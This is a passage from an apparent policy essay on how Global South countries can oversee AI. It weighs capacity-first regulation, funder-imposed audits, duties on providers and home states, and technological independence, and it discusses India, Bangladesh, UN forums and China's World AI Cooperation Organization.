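- limited fiscal efficiency, where the state finds it costly to raise money through taxes.

The last of these can be stated formally. Let $\lambda$ be the extra cost to society of raising one unit of tax revenue, for instance through distorted business decisions. An inspection that costs the state $c$ is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $(1+\lambda)c$ of harm. Laffont took $\lambda$ to be about 0.3 in rich countries and higher in poor ones. A $50,000 audit must then prevent more than $65,000 of harm in a rich country, but more than $100,000 where $\lambda$ is 1. A poor state should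 therefore be more selective about which systems it inspects, even if it cares just as much about the people affected.

The standard economics of deterrence gives another reason to concentrate inspections. A company that cares only about money complies with a rule if $pF > k$, where $p$ is the chance that an inspector catches a violation, $F$ is the fine and $k$ is the cost of complying. A hypothetical regulator can inspect 60 of the country's 600 deployers each year, and catches every violation at the companies it inspects. The fine is $50,000 and compliance costs $20,000. If the regulator spreads its inspections evenly, $p$ is 0.1 and the expected fine is $5,000, so companies ignore the rule. If it covers only the 100 deployers in banking and health, $p$ rises to 0.6 and the expected fine to $30,000, so those companies comply, but the other 500 face no inspection.

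In theory, a fine of $250,000 would deter all 600 with the same staff, as a supporter of broad law could point out. But a large fine also makes bribing the inspector more attractive, and it deters nobody if the company expects a court or a new minister to cancel it. Which policy is better depends on which weakness a country has. Estache and Wren-Lewis draw much the same lesson for utilities and do not offer one model for all developing countries.

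Their framework also complicates the call for a single regulator. Putting all the engineers in one office makes sense when they are scarce, but if accountability is the problem, it means a company or a president needs to win over only that office. Laffont's models suggest that dividing powers between regulators makes capture harder, and that poor countries have more to gain from doing so but also find it more expensive.

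### What the view recommends

Chowdhury and Das name four foundations: government databases that can exchange data, one well-funded regulator with real authority, training for civil servants before their departments deploy AI, and a focus on two or three sectors.

Human review of individual cases often depends on data exchange between agencies. If welfare software rejects an applicant because of an outdated income record, the reviewer needs to see the current one. If the tax office's database cannot share data with the welfare agency's, the reviewer has only the record the software used and will probably confirm the mistake. Bangladesh's government now plans a single digital identity built on X-Road, the data-exchange system developed in Estonia, and intends to link every identity to bank accounts and the tax authority. That would help an honest reviewer a good deal, but it would also make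 surveillance easier. Data exchange is therefore safe only if the law limits who may see the data, and those limits have to come early.

For governments short of staff, the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) recommends adapting existing laws on data protection, competition and consumer protection where possible, because this lowers the cost of enforcement. Nigeria's consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million in 2024 without any AI law. The paper also recommends that governments intervene where they have the most visibility, usually where an organisation deploys or uses a system rather than where a foreign company trains it. A health ministry can check how a tumour classifier performs in its own hospitals even if it never sees the training data.

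The institute only partly supports the capacity-first view. Its paper is about binding law, calls regulation essential, and warns that inaction worsens risks and inequality. It also recommends regulatory sandboxes as a cheap way for officials to learn, though digital rights groups distrust sandboxes for the reasons Sequera Buzarquis gives.

Choosing the sectors is harder than the recommendation suggests. Chowdhury and Das list biased credit decisions, deepfakes used against women and facial recognition without legal authority as present harms, but they praise Rwanda for focusing on healthcare, farming and rural services. A government picking two or three sectors by itself will tend to pick those where it hopes AI will bring growth, and it has a reason to leave out its own police.

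### India's guidelines as an example

India's government has adopted something close to this approach. The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published by its technology ministry in November 2025, conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now because existing laws can deal with many of the risks. They favour innovation over precautionary restraint, all else being equal, and rely largely on voluntary measures by companies. A cross-government group coordinates policy with help from an expert committee, and the country's AI Safety Institute works on testing and research. The guidelines also call for a national database of AI incidents, so that officials can base later rules on harm in India instead of on foreign lists of risks.

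An advisory the ministry issued in March 2024 helps to explain the caution. It told technology companies to seek government approval before launching certain AI tools, but the government withdrew the requirement after companies objected, as the Tony Blair Institute recounts. Estache and Wren-Lewis would class this as a commitment problem, because a company that has seen one rule withdrawn within weeks has less reason to prepare for the next.

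Binding rules have followed the guidelines in only some areas. Later in November 2025 the government issued the rules that put its 2023 data protection law into effect, with most duties due to start in May 2027. The largest data holders will have to check that their algorithmic software is not likely to endanger people's rights. But the law gives individuals no right to have a person review an automated decision, so a rejected borrower has less protection on paper than one in Ethiopia. In February 2026 the government required platforms to label AI-generated content and cut the deadline for removing unlawful material after an official order from 36 hours to three. This is narrow regulation aimed at a harm that people already suffer. It may also weaken human oversight, since three hours leaves little time for anyone to check whether an order is justified.

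India is a favorable place to test this view because it has an experienced central bank, strong courts and a market that no large AI company wants to leave. Even if relying on existing law works there, it may not work in Chad, which has much less existing law and fewer people to apply it.

### Whether the later stage arrives

Defenders of this approach can point to plans that set out later stages when critics fear that regulation will never come. Bangladesh's draft policy included annual reports and a mandatory review in 2028, and was to expire in 2030, when a permanent AI Act would replace it. India's guidelines set short-, medium- and long-term actions, and defer new laws until new risks call for them. A regulator that has spent three years working on lending software should also write better rules for hiring software than a committee with no such experience.

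Bangladesh's record shows how weak such triggers can be. The government drafted an AI strategy in 2019–20, but almost none of it was carried out, according to Wasif. It never finalised a 2024 draft policy. The 2026 draft set a date for its review but had no legal force, so the next government was free to start again. India's trigger depends on a judgement about risk, and the ministry that promotes the AI industry has a large say in it. Neither Bangladesh's 2026 draft nor India's document ties the next stage to a measure of capacity, such as the number of trained inspectors or completed audits.

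A statute could set a firmer trigger. Parliament could grant a right to human review in lending and welfare immediately, and set dates for extending it to hiring, education and policing unless Parliament votes for a delay. Ministers would then have to defend any delay in public. Indonesia's missing data agency shows that a legal deadline cannot make a government create an institution, but a deadline does give critics a specific commitment to cite and may give a judge something to enforce.

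Delay also benefits companies more than regulators. The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* (2026) argues that low- and middle-income countries are well placed to lead in AI adoption, partly because they have fewer old systems to replace. If that is right, banks and ministries will build their procedures around automated decisions while the regulator is still recruiting, and a right to human review will meet more of the resistance it met in Brazil.

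## The case for placing the duty on those who build and fund AI

Advocates of early law and advocates of narrow regulation both give the main responsibility for oversight to the government of the country where an AI system affects people. A third group would shift much of that responsibility to those who control, profit from or fund the system: the provider, the provider's home government, and the development banks, aid agencies and foundations that pay for AI projects in poorer countries. They argue that if a company in California trained a model and a data centre in Singapore runs it, officials in Dhaka cannot examine it, however well their parliament drafts the law.

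### Finding someone to hold to account

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe the problem from their work as auditors. One system they examined scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country, and an academic centre on another continent helped develop it. When the documentation is in one country, the training process in a second and the children in a third, each party can truthfully say that the obligation belongs to someone else. A state that makes up a small share of the provider's market may be unable to force the provider to answer.

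Treaties on nuclear accidents make the plant's operator liable for the damage, whoever else contributed to it, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists this approach, called liability channelling, among the options for AI harm that crosses borders, along with strict liability (payment without proof of fault) and shared compensation funds. All of them need agreement between states, which is hard to get while the leading states are competing over AI.

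A state can check a system's results without seeing the model, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard stress. But if a welfare ministry finds that its software refuses applicants from one region twice as often as those from elsewhere, it can't make a foreign provider correct the model, and it can't learn whether the same fault has appeared in other countries. The case for placing duties on those who build and fund AI abroad is therefore strongest for correcting faults and disclosing them.

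### The argument about funders

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across the Global South in ten years. They attribute this to a lack of funded demand rather than a lack of skill. In their view, people become auditors when somebody pays for audits, and at present nobody with power over these systems has to. This implies, contrary to the capacity-first view, that training auditors before anyone must hire them would achieve little.

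They estimate that $350 million to $600 million a year goes specifically to AI in development, most of it from about a dozen institutions. To their knowledge, none of these makes independent evaluation a binding condition. The World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, which sets safeguards for the projects the Bank lends to, does not mention AI. They find the same gap at newer funds such as Current AI, which started with $400 million in 2025, and at the McGovern Foundation, which Dhar heads.

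Their proposal is five clauses that would fit in a grant agreement. Funders would:

- make independent evaluation a condition of the money, in proportion to the system's power over people, from design through deployment, and pay for it out of the deployment budget;
- evaluate what happens to people rather than how the model performs on tests, drawing on communities and local experts;
- add AI risk to the checks they already run on applicants and to their existing impact evaluations;
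- write publication into the contract, before there are any findings to suppress;
- spend on open tools and test sets that work with any company's model.

The publication clause comes from Eticas's experience. The group, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard write for, delivered its audit of the child-scoring system in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released it. The last clause responds to deals such as the $200 million partnership that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026. Galdon Clavell and Magaard fear the partnership will tie a generation of health, education and farming projects to one company's model.

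They have a stake in auditing. The Eticas Foundation published the paper, the foundation's commercial sister company sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. They disclose these ties, but their statements that audits are cheap and that every system they examined had material problems rest on their own record, part of which outsiders cannot check.

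Galdon Clavell and Magaard's claim that a small number of funders finance most consequential AI in the Global South looks too strong given their own figures. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion from 2024 to 2028, or some $850 million a year, which is more than their estimate for all development funding of AI. The claim is more plausible for Malawi than for Brazil or India, but even in Malawi a private lender buys software with its own money. They reply that the same clauses would work in a procurement contract or a national budget, which is true, but the government using the system would then have to impose the condition on itself.

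### Whether the precedents transfer

The first precedent is clinical trial registration. In 2005, medical journal editors made advance registration a condition of publication, and registrations on the main US database tripled within two years. Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that the share of large publicly funded heart trials reporting a benefit fell from 57% before mandatory registration to 8% afterward. They interpret the drop as a measure of how distorted the earlier results were.

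That figure comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which is more cautious. It compares 30 trials published before 2000 with 25 published from 2000 on, a dividing line five years before the editors' rule. All of the later trials had registered in advance and none of the earlier ones had, so it is hard to separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around then. Kaplan and Irvin conclude that registration "may have contributed". Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some outcome other than the declared one, which favours registration as an explanation, because without it the researchers might have presented that benefit as the main result.

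Journals could enforce their rule because researchers wanted publication, which came only after the work was finished. A funder, by contrast, has often paid most of the money by the time an AI system goes into use. Medical funders have also been slow to police their own grantees. O'Riordan, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Are European clinical trial funders policies on clinical trial registration and reporting improving?*, scored 25 large funders on 11 practices that the World Health Organization recommends. The average score was 5.4. Fifteen of the funders had pledged to adopt all 11 practices, but only one, Britain's National Institute for Health Research, had done so. Ten of the 19 funders with an earlier score had tightened their policies within a year. But an AI audit takes data, staff and months of work, which is much more than filling in a form to register a trial.

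The Equator Principles, the second precedent, are closer to the proposal. Banks that have adopted them since 2003 promise to finance large projects only if the borrower assesses and manages the social and environmental risks. Galdon Clavell and Magaard credit them with building new professions and giving communities recourse. *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026), by BankTrack, a group that campaigns against harmful bank lending, casts doubt on the recourse. BankTrack looked for evidence of community engagement and of a complaints process in 37 high-risk projects, and in 24 it found evidence of only one or neither. According to BankTrack, some banks answered that these existed but that client confidentiality kept them from proving it. Banks need the client's consent to publish a project's name.

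A publication clause would deal with the secrecy, but it would not stop funders from leaving. JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Wells Fargo and Bank of America withdrew, according to Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group*, and membership has fallen from 138 institutions to 126. The principles' $10 million minimum for project finance is another problem, because a scoring system that costs far less can affect millions of people.

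Development banks may offer a better model than either precedent. The World Bank's safeguards bind borrowers through the loan agreement, and since 1993 people harmed by a project have been able to complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel. If the safeguards covered AI, a family wrongly scored by a Bank-funded system could complain to the panel even in a country without an AI regulator.

### Whose terms, and whose evaluators

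Funding conditions have a bad history in the Global South, where many people remember the spending cuts and privatisations that lenders demanded in the 1980s. A foundation in Seattle that decides what counts as a fair algorithm in Malawi could repeat the pattern on a smaller scale. Galdon Clavell and Magaard answer that each region must develop and keep its own evaluators, with local people in the senior posts.

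The history of impact evaluation, which measures whether aid projects work, shows why they need that condition. *Scoping the impact evaluation capacity in sub-Saharan Africa* (Erasmus, Jordaan and Stewart, 2020) found 1,718 such studies of the region from 1990 to 2015, 71% of which had no African author based in Africa. The rest involved 1,520 African researchers in 34 countries, many more than talk of missing capacity suggests, but only 14% of them had been first author on a study. More than three quarters of the studies with African authors were about health. *Diagnostic on the supply and demand* (2023) found that in Benin and Uganda, donors' preference for international evaluators kept local ones out, and foreign consultants usually led the teams. More recently, the Washington think tank CGD found a growing number of organisations headquartered in the region that can do this work, a significant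 share of them with US government support. Capacity therefore seems to follow funded demand, but it grows fastest among those the funders choose to hire.

In February 2026 the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome announced $60 million to evaluate AI health tools, according to the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026). The scheme's rules, in EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026), require the lead applicant to be registered and working in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia, the project leader to live in the region, and at least 80% of the money to go to organisations there. The scheme is voluntary, though, so an organisation that suspects its tool works badly can choose not to apply for an evaluation.

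Its larger grants, which run to $3 million each, also give an idea of the cost. If the main funders set aside 5% of their AI spending for evaluation, they would have $17.5 million to $30 million a year, enough for five to ten studies of that size or at least 350 audits at $50,000 each. They would have to reserve the expensive studies for the systems with the most power over people, in line with the first clause.

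Hiring locally answers only part of the objection, because an evaluator in Nairobi may still have to use a checklist written in Seattle. Using the host country's data protection or equality law as the standard, where it has one, would help more, but dependence on the funder would remain. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite the Demographic and Health Surveys, which the US aid agency USAID had financed since 1984, as a model of lasting infrastructure, but the US government ended that programme in 2025.

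### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Some campaigners want states to accept such duties on a principle taken from climate law. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, states have common but differentiated responsibilities, which means that all must protect the global environment but some owe more than others. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 accordingly set binding emission limits for industrialised countries and none for developing ones. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target, and rich countries must provide finance. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) attributes the principle's place in the Paris text largely to India's forceful campaigning.

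Global Digital Justice Forum's *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities* (2026) gives the principle's two usual grounds as historical emissions and economic capability. Those who contributed more to the problem owe more, and so do those who can better afford to pay. Philosophers often add a third ground, benefit, under which a country that grew rich from an activity owes something to those it harmed, even if nobody knew of the harm at the time.

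Civil society groups have gone furthest in applying this principle to AI. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, examined AI and climate inequality together after a 2021 roundtable and recommended an overhauled version of the principle for both. In May 2026 the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of groups working for people in the South, asked the UN to make the principle a "ground norm" of AI governance. It repeated the demand in July with another network, the Global South Alliance, in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026).

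Governments have been less consistent. According to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, in December 2025 the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, regretted that a UN declaration on digital cooperation left the principle out. The United States also dissociated itself from various provisions. Seven months later, at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, the bloc's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) did not mention the principle and asked instead for "innovative voluntary financing options".

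The analogy works best for frontier AI. A few companies in two countries build the most capable models, and a serious failure could cross borders as emissions do. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) treats this cross-border risk as perhaps the best argument for involving more countries, since rules against such risks have to be global to work. The ability-to-pay principle also applies easily to AI, because it does not require proof of who caused which harm. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that taxes on AI profits, services or specific activities could fund regulatory capacity. The companies' home governments would still have to agree to send some of the revenue abroad.

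Contribution is harder to transfer from climate policy to AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so negotiators can add up each country's share. AI harm has no such unit, and when welfare software wrongly refuses people, the ministry that chose the cut-off score may have contributed more than the foreign developer. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) describes the July statement as distinguishing developed from developing countries. That division is also wrong for AI, because China would owe less than Portugal. India also had leverage in Paris because no climate agreement can succeed without limiting its emissions, but frontier developers need nothing comparable from most of the South.

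Climate law and AI differ most in who is harmed when a poor state has lighter duties. In climate law the harm is spread across the world. With AI it may fall on that state's own citizens, and the index found credible evidence of unacceptable AI use by 35 governments. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) defends tying duties to capability because poorer states cannot deliver health care or social security to the same extent as richer ones. That is reasonable for services that cost money, but a government can refrain from scanning faces in a crowd without spending anything. The principle is therefore a better guide to who should pay for oversight than to which governments must respect rights. The Global Digital Justice Forum seems to accept this, since it also wants mandatory risk assessments and a moratorium on high-risk systems everywhere.

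### Whether home governments protect people abroad

The obvious weakness in relying on a provider's home state is that governments answer to their own voters. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies when a company puts a system on the EU market or when someone uses the system's output in the EU, so a European firm may sell a social scoring system abroad that it could not sell at home.

Some laws do reach further. The EU's due diligence directive of 2024 requires very large companies to look for and act on human rights abuses among their suppliers abroad. It would probably cover the image labeller whose contractor works for such a company. It would not help a welfare applicant, because it mostly leaves out what customers do with a product. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to delay compliance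 until 2029.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Its definition of a catastrophe includes the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, wherever they live. A regulator in Accra can read the plans, but the incident reports go to officials in California. The law does not cover everyday harms such as a wrongly refused loan.

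Another route is to sue companies in their home courts. The UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers in 2019 and Nigerian communities in 2021 sue British parent companies over pollution from operations abroad. In the United States, where most frontier developers are based, the Supreme Court made human rights suits over harm abroad harder in a 2021 case about child labour on Ivorian cocoa farms.

Company policies may protect more people than any of these laws, at least on paper. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including credit, employment and essential government services, and they apply worldwide. Anthropic has a similar rule for some consumer-facing uses. A bank in Dhaka that builds its loan software on OpenAI's models must therefore provide human review, even though Bangladeshi law may not require it.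 But the rejected borrower is not a party to the bank's contract with OpenAI and will probably never hear of it, and OpenAI can change the policy at any time. If a bank downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, the developer cannot enforce such a rule, because it cannot see what the bank does with the model or cut off its access.

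## The case for technological independence and an equal vote on the rules

Protections that come from a foreign company's policy or a foreign parliament's law can disappear without the consent of the people they cover. A fourth group concludes that developing countries need technology they control and an equal vote on international rules. It includes the main bloc of developing-country governments at the UN and many campaigners who distrust those governments.

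### Why dependence weakens a regulator

In his foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar cites Peru's AI decree and Uruguay's law on platform work as proof that Southern governments have the legal skill to regulate. But he writes that the right to regulate means little when "infrastructure, standards, models, and capital sit elsewhere". Adams and colleagues argue similarly that the South relies on soft law because many governments are trying to attract investment and secure access to infrastructure that a few powerful companies dominate.

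A country's power to regulate a foreign supplier depends on how much each side would lose if the supplier left. Suppose the supplier earns a profit of $\pi$ a year in the country, and would have to spend $k$ a year to meet its rules, for instance by keeping records that a regulator can inspect. The supplier will stay only if $\pi > k$. The government can credibly insist on the rule only if the harm it prevents, $H$, exceeds $D$, the damage the country would suffer if the supplier left. If the hospitals, schools and tax office all run on one company's cloud, $D$ is very large, and the government may drop the rule even though the supplier would have stayed.

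The case for technological independence is that a domestic or open-source alternative lowers $D$, and the case for negotiating together is that joint rules raise $\pi$. A supplier that earns $2 million in each of ten countries and must spend $5 million to comply will leave a country that regulates alone, but it won't leave all ten if the same records satisfy every regulator.

Recent events give the argument some support. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced AI chips most countries, including India and Brazil, could buy. It withdrew the rule in May. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. No Indian authority had asked for this, and Microsoft restored the services only after Nayara sued in Delhi. After Nigerian agencies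 fined Meta, the company said in court papers in 2025 that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in the country. The agencies held firm and Meta stayed, but Nigeria has more than 200 million people, and a much smaller country such as Togo could not count on the same result.

Still, bargaining power explains less than Dhar suggests. Peru depends on the same foreign suppliers as its neighbours and adopted binding rules anyway. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have plenty of capital, yet binding rules are rare across the Middle East. A government also needs little foreign help to publish a list of the AI systems it uses, but no African country in the index requires this. Dependence probably matters more for enforcing rules against foreign providers than for writing them.

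### How much independence a country can afford

In a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing-country governments, Danish (2026) warns that most Southern countries risk permanently supplying data and cheap labour while the profits go elsewhere. Danish argues in the paper, *AI and the Global South*, that without cooperation these countries face a choice between dependency and irrelevance, and remain exposed to "geopolitical bullying and vendor lock-in", a phrase quoted from two other writers.

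Full independence is out of reach for nearly all countries in the Global South, as Danish accepts. Danish's paper includes an estimate that countries will spend about $1.3 trillion by 2030 on "sovereign AI", meaning domestic data centres, locally trained models, independent supply chains and national talent. Bringing everyone online by 2030 would cost a further $2.6 trillion to $2.8 trillion, and only 23% of people in low-income countries now use the internet. In 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* reported that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models. This can be true only if China is not counted as a developing country.

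Danish therefore recommends pooling resources and adapting open-source models. Latin American countries launched Latam-GPT, a model trained on the region's own data, in September 2025. South Africa used its G20 presidency to start AI for Africa, a voluntary scheme meant to widen access to computing power, data sets and training.

Human oversight requires much less than sovereign AI. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a health ministry that wants to check a tumour classifier needs modest hardware, some competent staff, its own scans and a contract that permits the test. Governments can write such terms into their purchasing rules. Chile's 2023 procurement directive covers bias mitigation and algorithmic auditing, and Australia's framework for government AI calls for suppliers to pass on knowledge to prevent agencies from becoming locked in. Only 26% of the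 countries in the index have any framework on the public procurement of AI. For most poor countries, better contracts are probably a faster way to gain leverage than a national data centre, though they can't help a regulator with a complaint about a private bank's AI.

### What governments and campaigners each want

Governments in the Global South mostly ask for technology, computing power and seats in the bodies that set the rules. At UN consultations in January 2026, the G77 and China stressed that developing countries lack infrastructure, connectivity and skills, and wanted talks on AI to stay strongly intergovernmental. In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (2026), Danish also calls for technology transfer and asks the UN's new AI panel to estimate how much value companies extract from Southern data.

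In September 2026 the UN Security Council held a session on AI, with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among the speakers. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technology designed elsewhere. She said they should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing. According to a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), 128 delegations raised AI at the UN's meetings that month, up from five in 2022.

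Countries can want a say in the rules without wanting strict ones. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told a Shanghai conference in July that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to seize the opportunities, as Chen (2026) reported in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*. On that point, his view is closer to the capacity-first view than to Dhar's.

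Civil society groups share the complaint about dependence but want limits on power as well. The Global Digital Justice Forum has 45 member organisations and the Global South Alliance 26, by the count in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. In their joint statement of July 2026 the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance described the emerging AI order as lacking legitimacy. Along with duties that vary by country, they called for:

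- an end to "AI extractivism", by which they mean taking labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South without giving its people a say or a fair share;
- action against corporate impunity across the supply chains for data and AI;
- data rules that are fair between countries;
- investment in publicly owned computing power for the whole world.

Those demands are aimed mainly at companies, Chinese as well as American. The Global South Alliance addressed limits on states more clearly in a separate submission to the UN, where it asked for agreed "red lines" around uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights and democracy, according to CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*. These red lines would apply to police forces in the South as well as to companies in California.

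### Who gets a vote, and on what

The complaint about voice relies heavily on the count of 118 countries left out of the main discussions on AI governance. The UN AI Advisory Body published that figure in 2024 after examining seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 safety summit. The G7 members were party to all seven initiatives, and the 118 countries were party to none. The count excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, which every member state could help to shape.

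It is also out of date. By March 2026, 92 countries had signed the declaration from that February's AI summit in New Delhi, the first in the series held in the Global South. At most 75 of the UN's 193 members had belonged to any of the seven earlier initiatives, so at least 17 of the signatories had belonged to none.

Four bodies or events of 2026 have given Southern countries a larger role in AI governance. The table draws mainly on a May 2026 South Centre brief by Narayanan and Danish and a legal analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law.

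| Forum | Who takes part | What it can decide | What it offers on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving for three years in a personal capacity | Nothing binding; the experts assess existing research | Evidence on AI's risks and impacts |
| New Delhi summit | 92 countries signed its declaration | Voluntary commitments | "Secure and trusted AI" is one of seven themes; some AI companies promised better multilingual testing |
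| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | All UN members, with companies and civil society | No rules; the co-chairs, Estonia and El Salvador, draft a summary | Human oversight is a theme, together with human rights |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai | 38 founding members | Joint projects and coordination of rules and standards, by consensus or a two-thirds vote | A general aim of safe, ethical and trustworthy AI |

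Countries disagreed unusually openly about the panel's membership. The General Assembly approved the 40 experts on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and two countries abstaining. The experts later chose Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as co-chairs.

North and South had earlier disagreed over how far governments should influence the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented the bloc of developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Northern governments fiercely opposed any such role. On the UN's climate panel, by comparison, governments help choose the questions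 and must approve the summaries, and a full cycle takes six or seven years, whereas the AI panel reports every year.

Northern governments largely won that argument, so the South gained experts on the panel, but its governments gained little control over it. That may be better for human oversight, because governments that can edit a scientific summary have a reason to soften a passage on police surveillance. The panel is less well protected from industry influence than from government influence, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies.

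The New Delhi summit produced one promise directly relevant to oversight, a commitment by frontier AI companies to stronger testing across languages and local contexts. This might expose some of the failures that English-only testers miss. The companies are expected to report progress through a voluntary scheme that grew out of G7 talks, so the South cannot compel a company to keep reporting. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also called for a global AI fund at the summit.

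The Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July, comes closest to an equal hearing and is the only one of the four that names human oversight as a theme. But Magliveras points out that the UN's current initiatives cannot lead to binding AI law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. Attendance is also unequal in practice. The second session will be in New York, and Narayanan and Danish want the third and some later sessions held in the South because delegates face visa and travel problems.

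The Security Council can bind every state, but it has only 15 members, and five of them, including the United States, hold vetoes. That September, President Donald Trump dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax". Southern governments therefore have the most equal voice in the bodies with the least power to decide. More seats will not change this unless the countries that host the leading AI companies agree to accept the results.

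### What the Shanghai organisation can do

China's World AI Cooperation Organization is the only one of the four with a treaty and a formal vote for each member state. Its founders signed the treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South, and that Guterres said at the same event that every nation needs a seat at the table.

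Twenty-nine states signed that day, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia, Pakistan and most of ASEAN. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam attended another signing on 31 July. By November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

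Any state may apply, and the treaty sets no criteria for membership. A Council of all members decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, by two thirds of those present and voting. A quorum is two thirds of the members. With all 38 states as members, 26 would have to attend, and as few as 18 votes could pass a decision.

The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications, which worries Magliveras. Two states would then form a quorum, and he warns that one vote could settle a matter, although the other state would have to abstain. He also thinks the organisation could eventually adopt binding principles without a further treaty, and that the UN would find it hard to ignore them.

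The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, building capacity, and aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards. None of the functions Magliveras lists involves inspecting a system or hearing a complaint. A Kenyan whose loan application was rejected by software would gain nothing directly from Kenya's membership, though Kenyan regulators might gain training or a technical standard they could use.

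### Governments that misuse AI

Control over technology strengthens whoever holds power in a country, and some governments would use it against their own people. The 35 states where Adams and colleagues found evidence of unacceptable AI use include China, Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan, four founders of the Shanghai organisation. A police force that runs its own models in a national data centre is not bound by a foreign provider's ban on mass surveillance. Governments can also appeal to sovereignty to deflect criticism from abroad.

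Defenders of this view can answer that AI is no safer in Northern hands. By the index's classification, 16 of the 35 countries are Northern, including the United States, Britain and Germany. That is over 40% of the Northern countries in the sample, compared with about a fifth of the Southern ones. The comparison makes the South look somewhat better than it is, because the index detects misuse more easily in open countries. Even so, leaving AI to the North would not keep it from states that misuse it.

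Dependence has not prevented abuse either. Uganda, also one of the 35, bought its network of facial recognition cameras from the Chinese company Huawei. Foreign suppliers have sold similar equipment to many governments, and a supplier's home government has little reason to stop these sales if it wants the export earnings.

These replies show that foreign control is a poor safeguard, but they do not offer a better one. The civil society wing does, by asking for red lines that would bind both states and companies. The governments' demands include nothing comparable. Citizens can fairly ask for a say at home when their governments seek a seat in Geneva, but the record in both the North and the South is not encouraging. Of the 73 countries with a national AI policy, only 37 consulted civil society organisations on the draft, and only 25 have policies that give these organisations a continuing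 role.

The objection is therefore much stronger against the governments' version of the view. More technological control would be easier to defend in Colombia, where state bodies must disclose their algorithms, than in a country where nobody outside the interior ministry knows which systems the police use. Funders and neighbouring states could make disclosure a condition of sharing computing power, although many governments would call this another form of interference.

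### Whether Chinese support creates a new dependence

Countries that turn to China to escape American suppliers may become dependent on China instead. Chen reports that Beijing is courting the South with training and infrastructure while seeking more influence over global rules. Magliveras describes the Shanghai organisation as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. The campaigners are also wary, since they count Chinese corporations among the handful that dominate AI.

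One reply is that a second supplier helps even if its motives are selfish. A ministry that can move from an American cloud to a Chinese one has lowered $D$ and so has more leverage over both. This works only while moving remains easy. Once a country's identity system, official data and staff training are all built around one company's products, $D$ rises again, whatever the company's nationality.

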